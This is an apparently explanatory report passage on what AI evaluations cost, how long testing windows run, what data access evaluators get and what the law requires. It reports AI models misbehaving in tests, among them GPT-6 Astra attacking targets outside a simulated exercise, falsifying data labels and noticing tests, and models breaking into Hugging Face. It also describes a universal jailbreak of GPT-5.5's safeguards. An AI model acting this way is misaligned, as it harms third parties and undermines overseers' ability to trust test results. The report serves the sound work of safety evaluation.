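| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
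| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks already had large token budgets, which helps explain their small gains. HealthBench had a tiny one, but making it 600 times as large barely improved the models' scores. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an attack. The gains on FrontierMath are uncertain because the researchers used only 12 of its problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. A hacker's agent gets that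 kind of feedback from the attack itself, because it can see whether the break-in worked.

All of this applies to tests of capabilities. A larger budget per conversation would do little for the refund shop, because its agent needs only a few steps to answer a customer. The shop wants to know how often the agent pays the wrong person, and it would learn more by spending the same money on more conversations.

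Realistic tests can suggest less danger than cheap ones. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, which suggested that it could greatly help a beginner. But in the laboratory trial, the leading models of summer 2025 made no significant difference to whether beginners finished the work. The cheap test had probably overstated the risk, at least for people with so little experience. A developer who relies on it could pay for safeguards the model doesn't yet need or, if the test understates the risk, release a dangerous model.

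### Won't the prices fall?

Computing gets cheaper quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of reaching a given score on three benchmarks of science, mathematics and coding. That cost fell by a factor of about five to ten per year. If that continued for two years, the $55 million search for a one-in-10-million failure would cost between $550,000 and $2.2 million.

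But that would be the price of testing a model as capable as today's, and by then developers will be releasing better ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on the same benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. This can happen even as the price of a given level of capability falls. If tokens become ten times cheaper but the next improvement takes 100 times as many, the best model becomes ten times more expensive to run. Across all the models in the study's data, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose.

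The coding data were too thin to show that prices fell at all, and the study covers only fixed benchmarks, not long agent tasks. *Toward Agentic Robotics* (late 2026) provides a rough check. It reports more than 55,000 task runs with agents that control robots, for over $120,000 in model fees. That is about $2.20 a run, slightly more than HAL's average a year earlier. The tasks are too different for a proper comparison, but the price of a typical run has clearly not dropped to a few cents. The robot study also used more than 28,000 hours on graphics processors, which would add about $70,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour.

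Cheaper tokens don't reduce the other costs of these tests much. The biology trial would still need participants, a laboratory and staff even if the models were free. An unpublished software flaw would also still cost money, because its price depends on what governments and criminals will pay for it.

Falling prices can be a reason to spend more on testing now. In the talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier (2025) estimates that thorough and timely tests of new capabilities cost perhaps millions of dollars a year. But once a leading model has a new ability, other people can soon use that ability for a fraction of the original price. If testers wait until the test is affordable, the ability will become affordable to everyone else at about the same time.

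### Three budgets

A university group with $50,000 a year for computing could pay for either one comparison on the scale of HAL, with a single run per task, or about 27,000 runs of one agent, which is enough to find a failure that occurs once in 9,000 runs. Eight repetitions of HAL would cost more than six years of the group's budget, and a single GAIA run with an expensive agent would cost nearly three weeks of it. The group could still do useful work on cheap models or short tasks, and it could easily afford the $37 stress test. But it couldn't check a frontier developer's claims about rare failures by repeating the developer's tests.

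Independent evaluators have more money, but much of it comes from few sources. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of these evaluations internally. A small number of charities, companies and governments paid for most of the visible outside work, and some evaluators received money from developers whose models they help to test. The biology trial's cost was also shared, between the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, according to the forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

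The refund shop is a small deployer with perhaps $10,000 to spend before launch. Replaying 5,000 conversations would cost $9,200 at HAL's average price, but a refund chat is much shorter than most of HAL's tasks, so a more realistic price is 10 cents each, or $500 in total. That replay would pay for itself many times over, because it would reveal about 400 wrong refunds a month, a loss of €20,000 if the average refund is €50. Replaying 100,000 conversations to look for the forged note would cost another $10,000, and that trick currently costs the shop only one or two refunds a month. Three people attacking the agent for a week would cost $18,000 at METR's rate, so for a small company the wages of skilled testers are a bigger obstacle than the tokens.

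Most of the tests that outside groups can't afford are a small expense for a frontier developer with revenue of $10 billion a quarter. Such a company takes in $55 million in about half a day, the price of the biology trial in 25 minutes, and the price of HAL with eight repetitions in about four minutes. It also runs its own models at cost, while these figures are based on list prices. But its revenue must cover other expenses too, and the computers that run a test can't serve customers at the same time. The very largest tests are expensive even for a company of this size. Detecting whether a new model has halved a failure rate of one in 10 million would cost $1.4 billion at HAL's price, or 14% of the quarter's revenue, and no developer could do that for every release.

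## How much time do developers give testers?

A larger budget pays for more runs, but some parts of a test take days or weeks however much the evaluator spends. An outside evaluator has to fit them into the testing window, the time between its first access to a model and the model's release.

### What testers need the time for

Before the main runs, evaluators write or adapt their scenarios and look for the instructions, tools and token budget that bring out the model's best performance. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own scaffolds or repeat failed tests, and that they mostly find the obvious weaknesses.

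The runs themselves can be slow. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company's experts had the model attack a widely used web browser without giving it hints. Astra had a working attack after 29 hours. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and the model needed another 12 hours to defeat the public version. Repeating the whole exercise ten times in sequence would take 17 days. With enough computing power, all ten repetitions could run at once and finish in about two days.

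People also need time to read the results. AISI manually reviews results from all the capability evaluations it publishes, partly to check for cheating. Surprising results call for further experiments. AISI gave Astra simulated hacking exercises in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went after targets outside the exercise, for example by offering malicious code to an unrelated software project. When the instructions prohibited internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. But Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and when OpenAI released the model, AISI was still investigating whether this had influenced its behaviour.

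If a test exposes a fault, the developer needs time to fix it, and the testers need time to check the fix. Some tests take longer than any period developers have recently given testers. The $1.9 million biology trial, for example, took eight weeks in the laboratory alone.

### The known testing windows

Developers have no standard way of reporting how much time they give testers, so the evidence is scattered across system cards and evaluators' reports. Most of the entries below come from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list of such statements that miclchen collected with the help of an AI model and spot-checked. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) confirms the GPT-5.5 entry. The last entry comes from the Astra card, and the six-month figure for GPT-4 comes from a press report.

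| Model and release date | Evaluator | First access to release | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | Six months (reported) | Not stated |
| o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | About a week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 28 days | Three weeks |
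| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, 19 November 2025 | METR | 15 days | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 11 days | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | Not stated | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 21 days | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | 3 days |

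Since 2024, these evaluators have had between a few days and four weeks to run their tests. Only METR's testing period for GPT-5 reached 20 business days, the minimum that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most tests.

The table doesn't show a steady decline in testing time after GPT-4. METR had six days with o1-preview in 2024 and three weeks with GPT-5 a year later. AISI's time with Anthropic's models did fall, from eight days for Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, but two releases are too few to establish a trend. The table also leaves out tests whose length nobody published, which may have been longer or shorter.

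The entries also cover different kinds of testing. GPT-4's testers were a varied group of experts who explored the model broadly. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 only for biological risks, while other evaluators tested its hacking skills. An evaluator with 20 staff can do more in a week than one with three, and any evaluator can learn more in that time if it can see the model's full reasoning.

The number of days a tester has access to a model can overstate how long it spent testing. Apollo received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, which appears to give a window of 12 days. miclchen notes that Apollo has indicated its testing time was shorter. Apollo decided against giving a formal assessment because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop.

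### Complaints from testers

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time for safety tests. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had only days to examine o3, and people involved said the tests had become less thorough and had too few resources. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, one tester called the change "reckless".

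The report also said that OpenAI had committed to retraining models on specialised data to find out how far someone could misuse them, for instance to develop biological weapons, but had done this only with older and less capable models. It added that OpenAI gave testers checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. A former technical employee called this bad practice.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. No standard required the retraining tests, and OpenAI said it followed best practices and documented them openly. It later ran such a test on its gpt-oss models.

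METR had at least 15 days with o3, so some testers got more than a few days. The comparison with GPT-4 is also somewhat unfair, because a long, broad exploration of a new kind of system differs from focused tests on its successor. But automation speeds up running and grading tests much more than designing them or studying odd results.

Some evaluators made similar complaints to Axios in July 2026. They said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limited how much text could pass through it. They quickly reached the limit and couldn't finish large tests before the release.

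Suppose four evaluators share a connection that can handle 2 million tokens a minute, so each gets 500,000. One of them wants to run 50 hacking tasks five times each, with the same budget AISI used for GPT-5.5, 50 million tokens per attempt. If every attempt uses its whole budget, the test needs 12.5 billion tokens and takes more than 17 days. In an eight-day window, the evaluator could finish less than half of it. Because the developer sets the limit, the evaluator couldn't fix this by spending more money and would have to cut the token budget or the number of runs, which would weaken the test.

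A developer can raise that limit without moving the release date. Apollo had a fast connection to GPT-6 Astra for two of its three days and reports 30,000 runs of a single scenario, in which the model labelled data for research on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%) and in none of the 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm false data would do. These samples are large enough to measure a fairly rare failure.

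Apollo still didn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. The model had voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned. Apollo also cited the short testing window. The fast connection had allowed plenty of runs, but Apollo had little time to build tests that the model wouldn't recognise.

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators get short windows and limited connections because companies give access voluntarily. An evaluator that complains too loudly may not be invited back.

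### GPT-5.5 and a fix that AISI couldn't check

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for cyberattacks. Its experts needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting past the safeguards that works for many different requests. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model worked as an agent over several turns.

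OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times. But the version it gave AISI for checking had a configuration problem, so AISI couldn't verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI released the model on 23 April 2026 without that check.

OpenAI also had evidence from outside red teams that had attacked the safeguards. It reports that the final configuration blocked every serious jailbreak those teams had found and verified. This is good evidence that the known attacks had stopped working, but weaker evidence of how long a skilled attacker would need to find a new one. AISI had measured that time on the earlier version, so a second attempt by the same team would have been especially informative.

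Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should make such a decision alone. The article acknowledged that the new safeguards might be robust, and that OpenAI had further protections, such as monitoring requests and banning suspicious accounts.

The short testing window was probably not the main obstacle in this case. AISI could have repeated its six hours of work within a day or two if it had received a correctly configured version. Better safeguards might have taken much longer to break, but even several days of failed attacks would have been useful evidence. OpenAI could have obtained that evidence by sending a corrected version and delaying the release until AISI had finished.

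### Testing one version and releasing another

Evaluators often test a model that differs from the one the public gets. SecureBio examined two checkpoints of GPT-5.5, finished on 9 April, and noted that both differed slightly from the model OpenAI released two weeks later. It planned to repeat its tests on the released version. METR received an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and AISI an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers can avoid this, since METR had the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol.

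The model may have had more training since the test. Even if the model hasn't changed, the product around it may use different instructions, filters or tools. Developers themselves can get such settings wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI corrected Astra's published scores on a set of health tests 19 days after the release, because it had misconfigured the original tests.

A small change made after testing can introduce a serious fault. Suppose the refund shop's red team finishes on Wednesday, and on Thursday the engineers stop the forged note by telling the agent to ignore every message that mentions the payments department. This blocks the attack, but the agent now also ignores real approvals, so customers with valid claims don't get their money. The red team couldn't have found this fault because it didn't exist when they tested.

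Giving evaluators more time can widen the gap between the model they test and the one the company releases. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly over 20 business days, so the version evaluators receive at the start may be too different from the released version. If evaluators get only the final version, their results apply to the right model, but the developer has little time to act on them.

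Developers can reduce this problem by giving testers early access for the slow work and reserving a few days at the end for a shorter test of the final version. The shop's engineers, for instance, could repeat the red team's 30 successful attacks, give the team another afternoon to look for new ones, and replay a few hundred ordinary conversations to see whether the fix has broken anything. If they found a serious fault, they would still have to postpone the launch.

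### The case for short windows

The time given to outside evaluators is only a small part of a developer's testing. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of them, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A company can repeat an automated test like this whenever the model changes, without waiting for outside evaluators.

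Outsiders can also begin before the final version exists, which gives them longer to test than the final window alone. Microsoft's red team spent several weeks on successive versions of GPT-5, although Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and so not an independent evaluator. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 partners with early access.

Developers can also release a model in stages, starting with a preview in which testers can examine the finished product while few people are able to misuse it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) announced on 26 June that a small group of trusted partners would get the models first, at the US government's request. The full *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) followed 13 days later.

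Testing also continues after a release, when outsiders can take as long as they like and be sure they are testing the released model. On 28 September 2026, 25 days after Astra came out, AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned attacks on outside software more often than OpenAI's previous models did.

A longer testing window means more work for a developer's staff, who have to supervise the evaluators and protect the model from theft or misuse, and it may delay the release. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage much of this burden, for example by appointing one person to deal with evaluators and by following common standards instead of negotiating each arrangement from scratch.

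Testing after release is a weak substitute if the fault is serious, because people can exploit the fault before testers find it. The developer of a hosted model can at least add filters or withdraw the model, but neither is possible for copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety testing after concluding that the model's hacking abilities might reach the highest level in its risk framework, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Yet Apollo had only three days to test the model, and AISI, which also had limited time, couldn't complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. A delay gives outside evaluators more time only if the developer shares the model with them early enough.

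### Testing during training and internal use

Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong time to focus on. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable and misaligned model could already cause harm during training or the developer's own tests. OpenAI's models, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Developers also use new models for their own programming and research before releasing them, often giving them access to valuable code and computers.

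METR made a similar argument in its August 2025 report on GPT-5. Some of the dangers METR studies can arise before a public release, so it also considered whether modest further development could make the model dangerous. METR wrote that developers would ideally make such an assessment before or during training and adapt it to their training plans.

METR has since proposed a way for outsiders to examine a company's internal use of AI. METR would look at incidents inside the company and ask whether training may be hiding signs of worse misalignment. It would also assess whether the company's agents could do serious harm undetected, and how much AI is speeding up AI development. METR ran risk assessment exercises from February to March and from August to October 2026. These lasted far longer than most of the testing windows in the table.

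OpenAI has moved some of its own tests earlier. After the Hugging Face breach, it introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it, followed by a period of restricted use, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) and the Astra card describe. It also paused work that didn't meet the new safety requirements until the work met them. These checks address Hobbhahn's concern about timing, but outsiders can't confirm the results unless they also get access at that stage.

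Early testing has its own difficulties. A model in training changes constantly, so a reassuring result may soon be out of date, and testing every checkpoint thoroughly would be very expensive. Outsiders would also see more of the company's secrets. Some safeguards can't be tested early because the developer hasn't built them yet.

The right time for a test depends on who could cause the harm. Criminals outside the company can't misuse a model until they get access to it, so testers should check the filters meant to stop them on the final version, shortly before release. A coding agent that might damage the company's own servers needs testing before anybody connects it to them, which may be months earlier.

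## Who has the data that realistic simulation needs?

Production data is harder to get than computing power or testing time. An evaluator can raise money for more computing, and a developer can postpone a release to allow more testing, but production data builds up only as people use a product, and the company that collects it usually can't share it. Engineers can invent test customers, but they need production logs to know how common each kind of customer is.

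Large developers have plenty of conversations with users, and the 1.3 million in OpenAI's replay study were only a sample. New developers and deployers have none, although an established shop deploying its first AI agent can start with old chats between customers and human staff. Customers may write differently to a machine, so the shop should switch to the agent's own conversations once it has enough of them.

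Outside evaluators may know how to run a replay, but they rarely have the conversations it requires. Companies usually can't share private conversations with researchers or with one another, as Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a post about OpenAI's work. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentLogs* that Microsoft researchers studied 13.5 million conversations with coding agents but published only aggregate figures. According to *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), even vetted researchers have no access to the replies that chat products give, so outsiders have to submit their own questions. This shows how a product answers a question, but not how often real users ask it.

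### What a large developer can't use

OpenAI's study left out people who had not consented, business customers and API users. It also left out conversations with attached files, employees' chats and Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users don't want to keep. The researchers checked their forecasts against conversations filtered in the same way, so this check could not show whether the forecasts were wrong for the rest of the traffic.

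Consent could bias the sample. People asking about an illness or a divorce have more reason than most to refuse permission or open a Temporary Chat. If many do, a replay will contain too few of the conversations in which a bad answer does the most harm, and adding more conversations from consenting users won't correct this. The gap in attached files should be easier to close, because Williams and colleagues attribute it to technical limits in their software. That gap would matter a lot to the refund shop, where customers send photographs to prove their goods arrived broken.

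Removing identifying details can also make a simulation less realistic. If the shop's software replaces every order number with asterisks, the agent can't look up the order and may suspect that it's being tested. To prevent this, the engineers would have to replace each order number with a fictional one and put the same fictional number in the mock database.

A feature that has not launched, such as the delivery address changes the shop plans to let its agent make, has no history to replay. New privacy rules can also change which conversations a developer may use. A failure rate might then rise or fall between two forecasts because the sample changed, even if the models behaved identically.

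### WildChat as a public substitute

OpenAI also tested whether outsiders could instead replay public conversations, using WildChat, a collection of about one million from April 2023 to May 2024. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, collected them by running two free chatbots, one on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4. Users had to agree twice to the publication of their chats, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). The collection still contained some personal information, which the collectors removed after other researchers alerted them.

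WildChat's users are not typical of ChatGPT's. *AI Fiction in the Wild* cites evidence that heavy users dominate, and suggests some users may have come because their country bans ChatGPT or because they wanted to try prohibited requests. The conversations are also short. In OpenAI's sample, about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the failure rates with the real ones in ChatGPT. On average, the WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. For a failure that really occurs 25 times in 100,000 replies, a factor of 2.44 means a forecast of about 10 or 61, and a factor of 1.75 means about 14 or 44. The WildChat forecasts were also right about which of two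 models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

That is a good result for conversations two to three years old. Sheahan and Carroll report somewhat different figures because they added two older models, o3 and GPT-5. In their analysis, 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an outsider forecasts 10 failures per 100,000 replies, the real rate is therefore likely to be between about one and 110. Forecasts this precise can be used to separate common failures from very rare ones, but not to check a developer's claim that it has halved a failure rate.

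Replaying old requests from WildChat can also expose faults that are new to a model. GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator about as often in the replay as it did in real use, although none of the original conversations contained this behaviour.

Outside evaluators would probably do worse than OpenAI did. OpenAI ran the models with the finished product's safety systems, which outsiders may not be able to reproduce. Outsiders also can't measure their own error without the private failure rates. Because WildChat came from people using OpenAI's models, it may predict the behaviour of other companies' models less well. Williams and colleagues urge other developers to run the same comparison on their own data.

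Newer public conversations exist, but they have problems too. An extended version, WildChat-4.8M, runs to 31 July 2025, according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026). The main release contains 3.2 million conversations and leaves out 1.54 million toxic ones, which a safety tester would particularly want. It also contains many repeated requests. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), a filter for repeated text cut about a million English conversations to 248,000. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in daily conversations and uses only conversations from before September 2024. ShareChat has 129,584 conversations with five companies' chatbots, but people chose to make them public, so they probably aren't a typical sample.

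### Public records of agents at work

WildChat was much worse at predicting failures in six of OpenAI's categories, all closely connected with agents' work, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll put the errors for these six at about 37 times those for the other categories, but the exact size of the gap is doubtful. The same post gives an average error of a factor of 3.6 for eight misalignment categories that include these six, and an ordinary average could not be so low if six of the eight missed by a factor of 37 or more. The two figures presumably measure error differently. But a separate score that allows for chance in counts of rare events also showed significantly worse forecasts for the agent-like categories, so WildChat is clearly weaker there.

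Two large public collections of real agent sessions appeared in 2026, both from software development. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions, with 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls, from developers who installed a logging tool and agreed to publish the records. The tool links the records to saved versions of the code, which would help a tester restore the files that the original agent saw. But the developers are early adopters and may not use agents the way most programmers do.

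AgentLogs is far larger, with 635,886 sessions from 40,565 public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Richards and colleagues didn't need developers to opt in, because the logs are public. They included sessions that ended in an error or produced code that nobody accepted, and a tester looking for failures needs those sessions. But GitHub's Copilot agent accounts for nearly all the sessions, and a quarter of them don't record which model it used. The records also often lack the instruction files and discussions that the agent could read, and a tester would have to recover these to rebuild the situation accurately.

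Other collections are smaller or less complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 5,785 sessions from SWE-chat with 14,789 chat histories that programmers had stored in public projects. TraceLab contains 4,265 conversations from 43 developers, but its creators removed the prompts and agent output before publication. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, finds that public datasets differ in format, annotation detail and collection method, so testers can't simply merge them.

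With these records, an outsider could attempt a replay of coding agents much like the one OpenAI ran on its employees' work, but would still have to simulate any tools and services that the project doesn't contain. Neither large collection comes with a comparison against private failure rates like the one OpenAI made for WildChat, so nobody can say how far off forecasts based on it would be. Records of programmers fixing software also won't help the refund shop estimate how often its agent pays the wrong customer.

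### Comparing 15 models

One advantage of public conversations over private logs is that anyone can test every company's models on the same ones. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies, including OpenAI. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned, without a list of failures to look for.

The resulting ranking closely matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for artificial stress tests. For the eleven models that appeared in both, the rank correlation was 0.973, where 1 means an identical order, and the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 possible pairs the same way. This is surprising, because WildChat consists mostly of short, everyday chats, whereas Petri's scenarios are designed to provoke deception, attempts to escape oversight and other serious misbehaviour.

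Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement. WildChat may pick up a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also governs what a model does when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts, following instructions badly or complying too readily, in which case the agreement reveals little about serious misbehaviour. They call the second explanation more cautious but don't know which is right. Comparing the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for the most serious behaviours alone would be a useful next test. Until then, the agreement is a poor reason to replace stress tests with ordinary conversations.

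The comparison also covers only eleven models, and the researchers had to infer the names of some models in the Petri chart from their release dates. The WildChat judge was an OpenAI model, which might favour other OpenAI models because they follow similar policies. When the researchers repeated the grading with o3, only five of the 105 pairs among the 15 models changed order. That makes it less likely that the ranking is specific to one judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

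### Working without the model's reasoning

Outside evaluators usually can't read a model's raw chain of thought either. Suppose the shop's agent tells a customer that the courier has lost a parcel. If its reasoning reads "I can't reach the courier, but this will satisfy her", the agent is lying. Without the reasoning, a grader may see only a false statement, which could be an honest mistake. The record of tool calls can help by showing whether the agent tried to contact the courier.

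OpenAI measured the loss by hiding the reasoning from its grader while still providing the tool calls and final replies. For the misalignment categories, the average error of the WildChat forecasts rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 in the paper, a difference that could be due to chance. With the two extra models in the post, it rose from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled in the category for models concealing their uncertainty, presumably because a confident answer looks much the same whether or not the model had doubts.

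Reasoning is also useful in capability tests. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that refuses or underperforms. According to a summary by MINT Research, Apollo Research wants evaluators to have bulk access to raw reasoning from versions of a model saved during training. This access could expose developers' trade secrets, so Apollo suggests that evaluators work on the developer's machines, with limits on how much text they can export.

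Access on a developer's premises has already helped with one investigation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and reconstructed the agents' exchanges from roughly 1,300 transcripts. That many transcripts can be enough to explain an incident. But by the rule of three, even a random sample of that size with no failures in it would rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 430, at 95% confidence.

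### Hiding the questions from the developer

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. When they test a model through the developer's service, the developer receives every question in readable form. The questions could then end up in training data, by accident or on purpose, and later models would score well because they had seen the test. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in roughly half of 31 models. Contracts and promises not to keep logs reduce the risk, but evaluators have to trust the developer to honour them. Evaluators could avoid the problem by running the model on their own computers, but developers almost never hand over the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

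In August 2026, Google announced a trial of a "double-blind" test, in which neither the evaluator nor the developer sees the other's secrets. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

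Both tests took place in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so even the computer's owner can't read it. The hardware also signs a digital fingerprint of the running software. Each side checks the fingerprint against the software it has agreed to, then Google sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted prompts. PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined, runs the test only after both sides have approved the code. The two sides can hide parts of their code from each other, but PySyft's tools check that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out. In the first test, AVERI alone decrypted the model's replies and graded them.

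The enclave protects the evaluator only if the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against the evaluator. In this trial, Google owned the model, provided the cloud computer and ran the service that verified the fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust Google more than it would have under the intended design. Rebuilding the model's software from open-source parts would also have taken Google too much engineering work, so outsiders couldn't inspect some of the code, and AVERI knowingly accepted this.

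The trial was still an advance on the previous attempt, because this time both sides had private material to protect. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that Anthropic and the British institute tried the method in 2024 with material that was already public, including the old model GPT-2. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for sensitive tests, such as those on cybersecurity or by government bodies.

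The public learned that the method works but not how safe the model is. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a score. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

Trask and colleagues cite earlier NVIDIA measurements in which encryption added less than 5% to the computing. Legal agreements and code review take far more effort, and both sides have to supply staff for them. The trial needed only one graphics processor, but the largest models run on many at once, so the next step is to extend the protection to such clusters.

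A double-blind test keeps the evaluator's questions secret but gives the evaluator no production data, though in principle the same method could let the evaluator test a model on that data. A developer could load its users' conversations and the new model into an enclave, the evaluator could add a grader, and only the failure rates would come out. In medicine, the MedPerf platform already tests AI models on patient data without the data leaving the hospital. The developer would still need its users' permission, so the evaluator's sample would have the same gaps as the developer's.

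## What testing do laws and agreements require?

Developers have mostly decided for themselves how much money, time and data to put into a test, and the law still leaves them much of that choice. The European Union requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, but it has postponed its testing rules for high-risk systems until December 2027. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and New York's similar law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. None of these laws requires a deployment simulation or a minimum number of test runs.

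| Instrument and status in December 2026 | Who has to comply | Testing | Time, staff and computing | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from 2 December 2027) | Suppliers of systems for listed uses, such as recruitment | Tests before sale against thresholds set in advance; real-world trials optional | No amounts | Mostly the supplier; national authorities can investigate |
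| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk (in force) | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Evaluation, including adversarial testing | No amounts | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it | Internal and usually outside evaluation | Qualified staff, adequate computing, usually at least 20 business days | EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Disclosure of methods and results | No amounts | State attorney general |
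| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Much the same companies | Disclosure | No amounts | A new state office and the attorney general |
| US federal agreements (voluntary) | Developers that agree | Access for government testers | Negotiated | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act sorts AI systems by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists the main high-risk uses, including sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who gets a loan. Handling refunds isn't among them, so the Act doesn't require the shop to test its refund agent. If the shop also let the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments, the agent would probably count as high-risk because it would be judging creditworthiness.

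Article 9 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires the supplier of a high-risk system to test it before putting it on the market. The supplier must choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" in advance, and must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The shop might decide that its agent can wrongly reject at most 1% of creditworthy customers. By the rule of three, about 300 test cases without a wrong rejection would show this at 95% confidence. But the Act sets neither figure, so the shop could choose a looser threshold and pass with far fewer runs.

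The European Commission's *Article 15* adds that the system must resist errors and attacks, including inputs designed to make it fail. A supplier can hardly show this without attacking the system, so the article comes close to requiring a stress test. The supplier chooses the method and the budget and, for most of the listed uses, also assesses its own compliance. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

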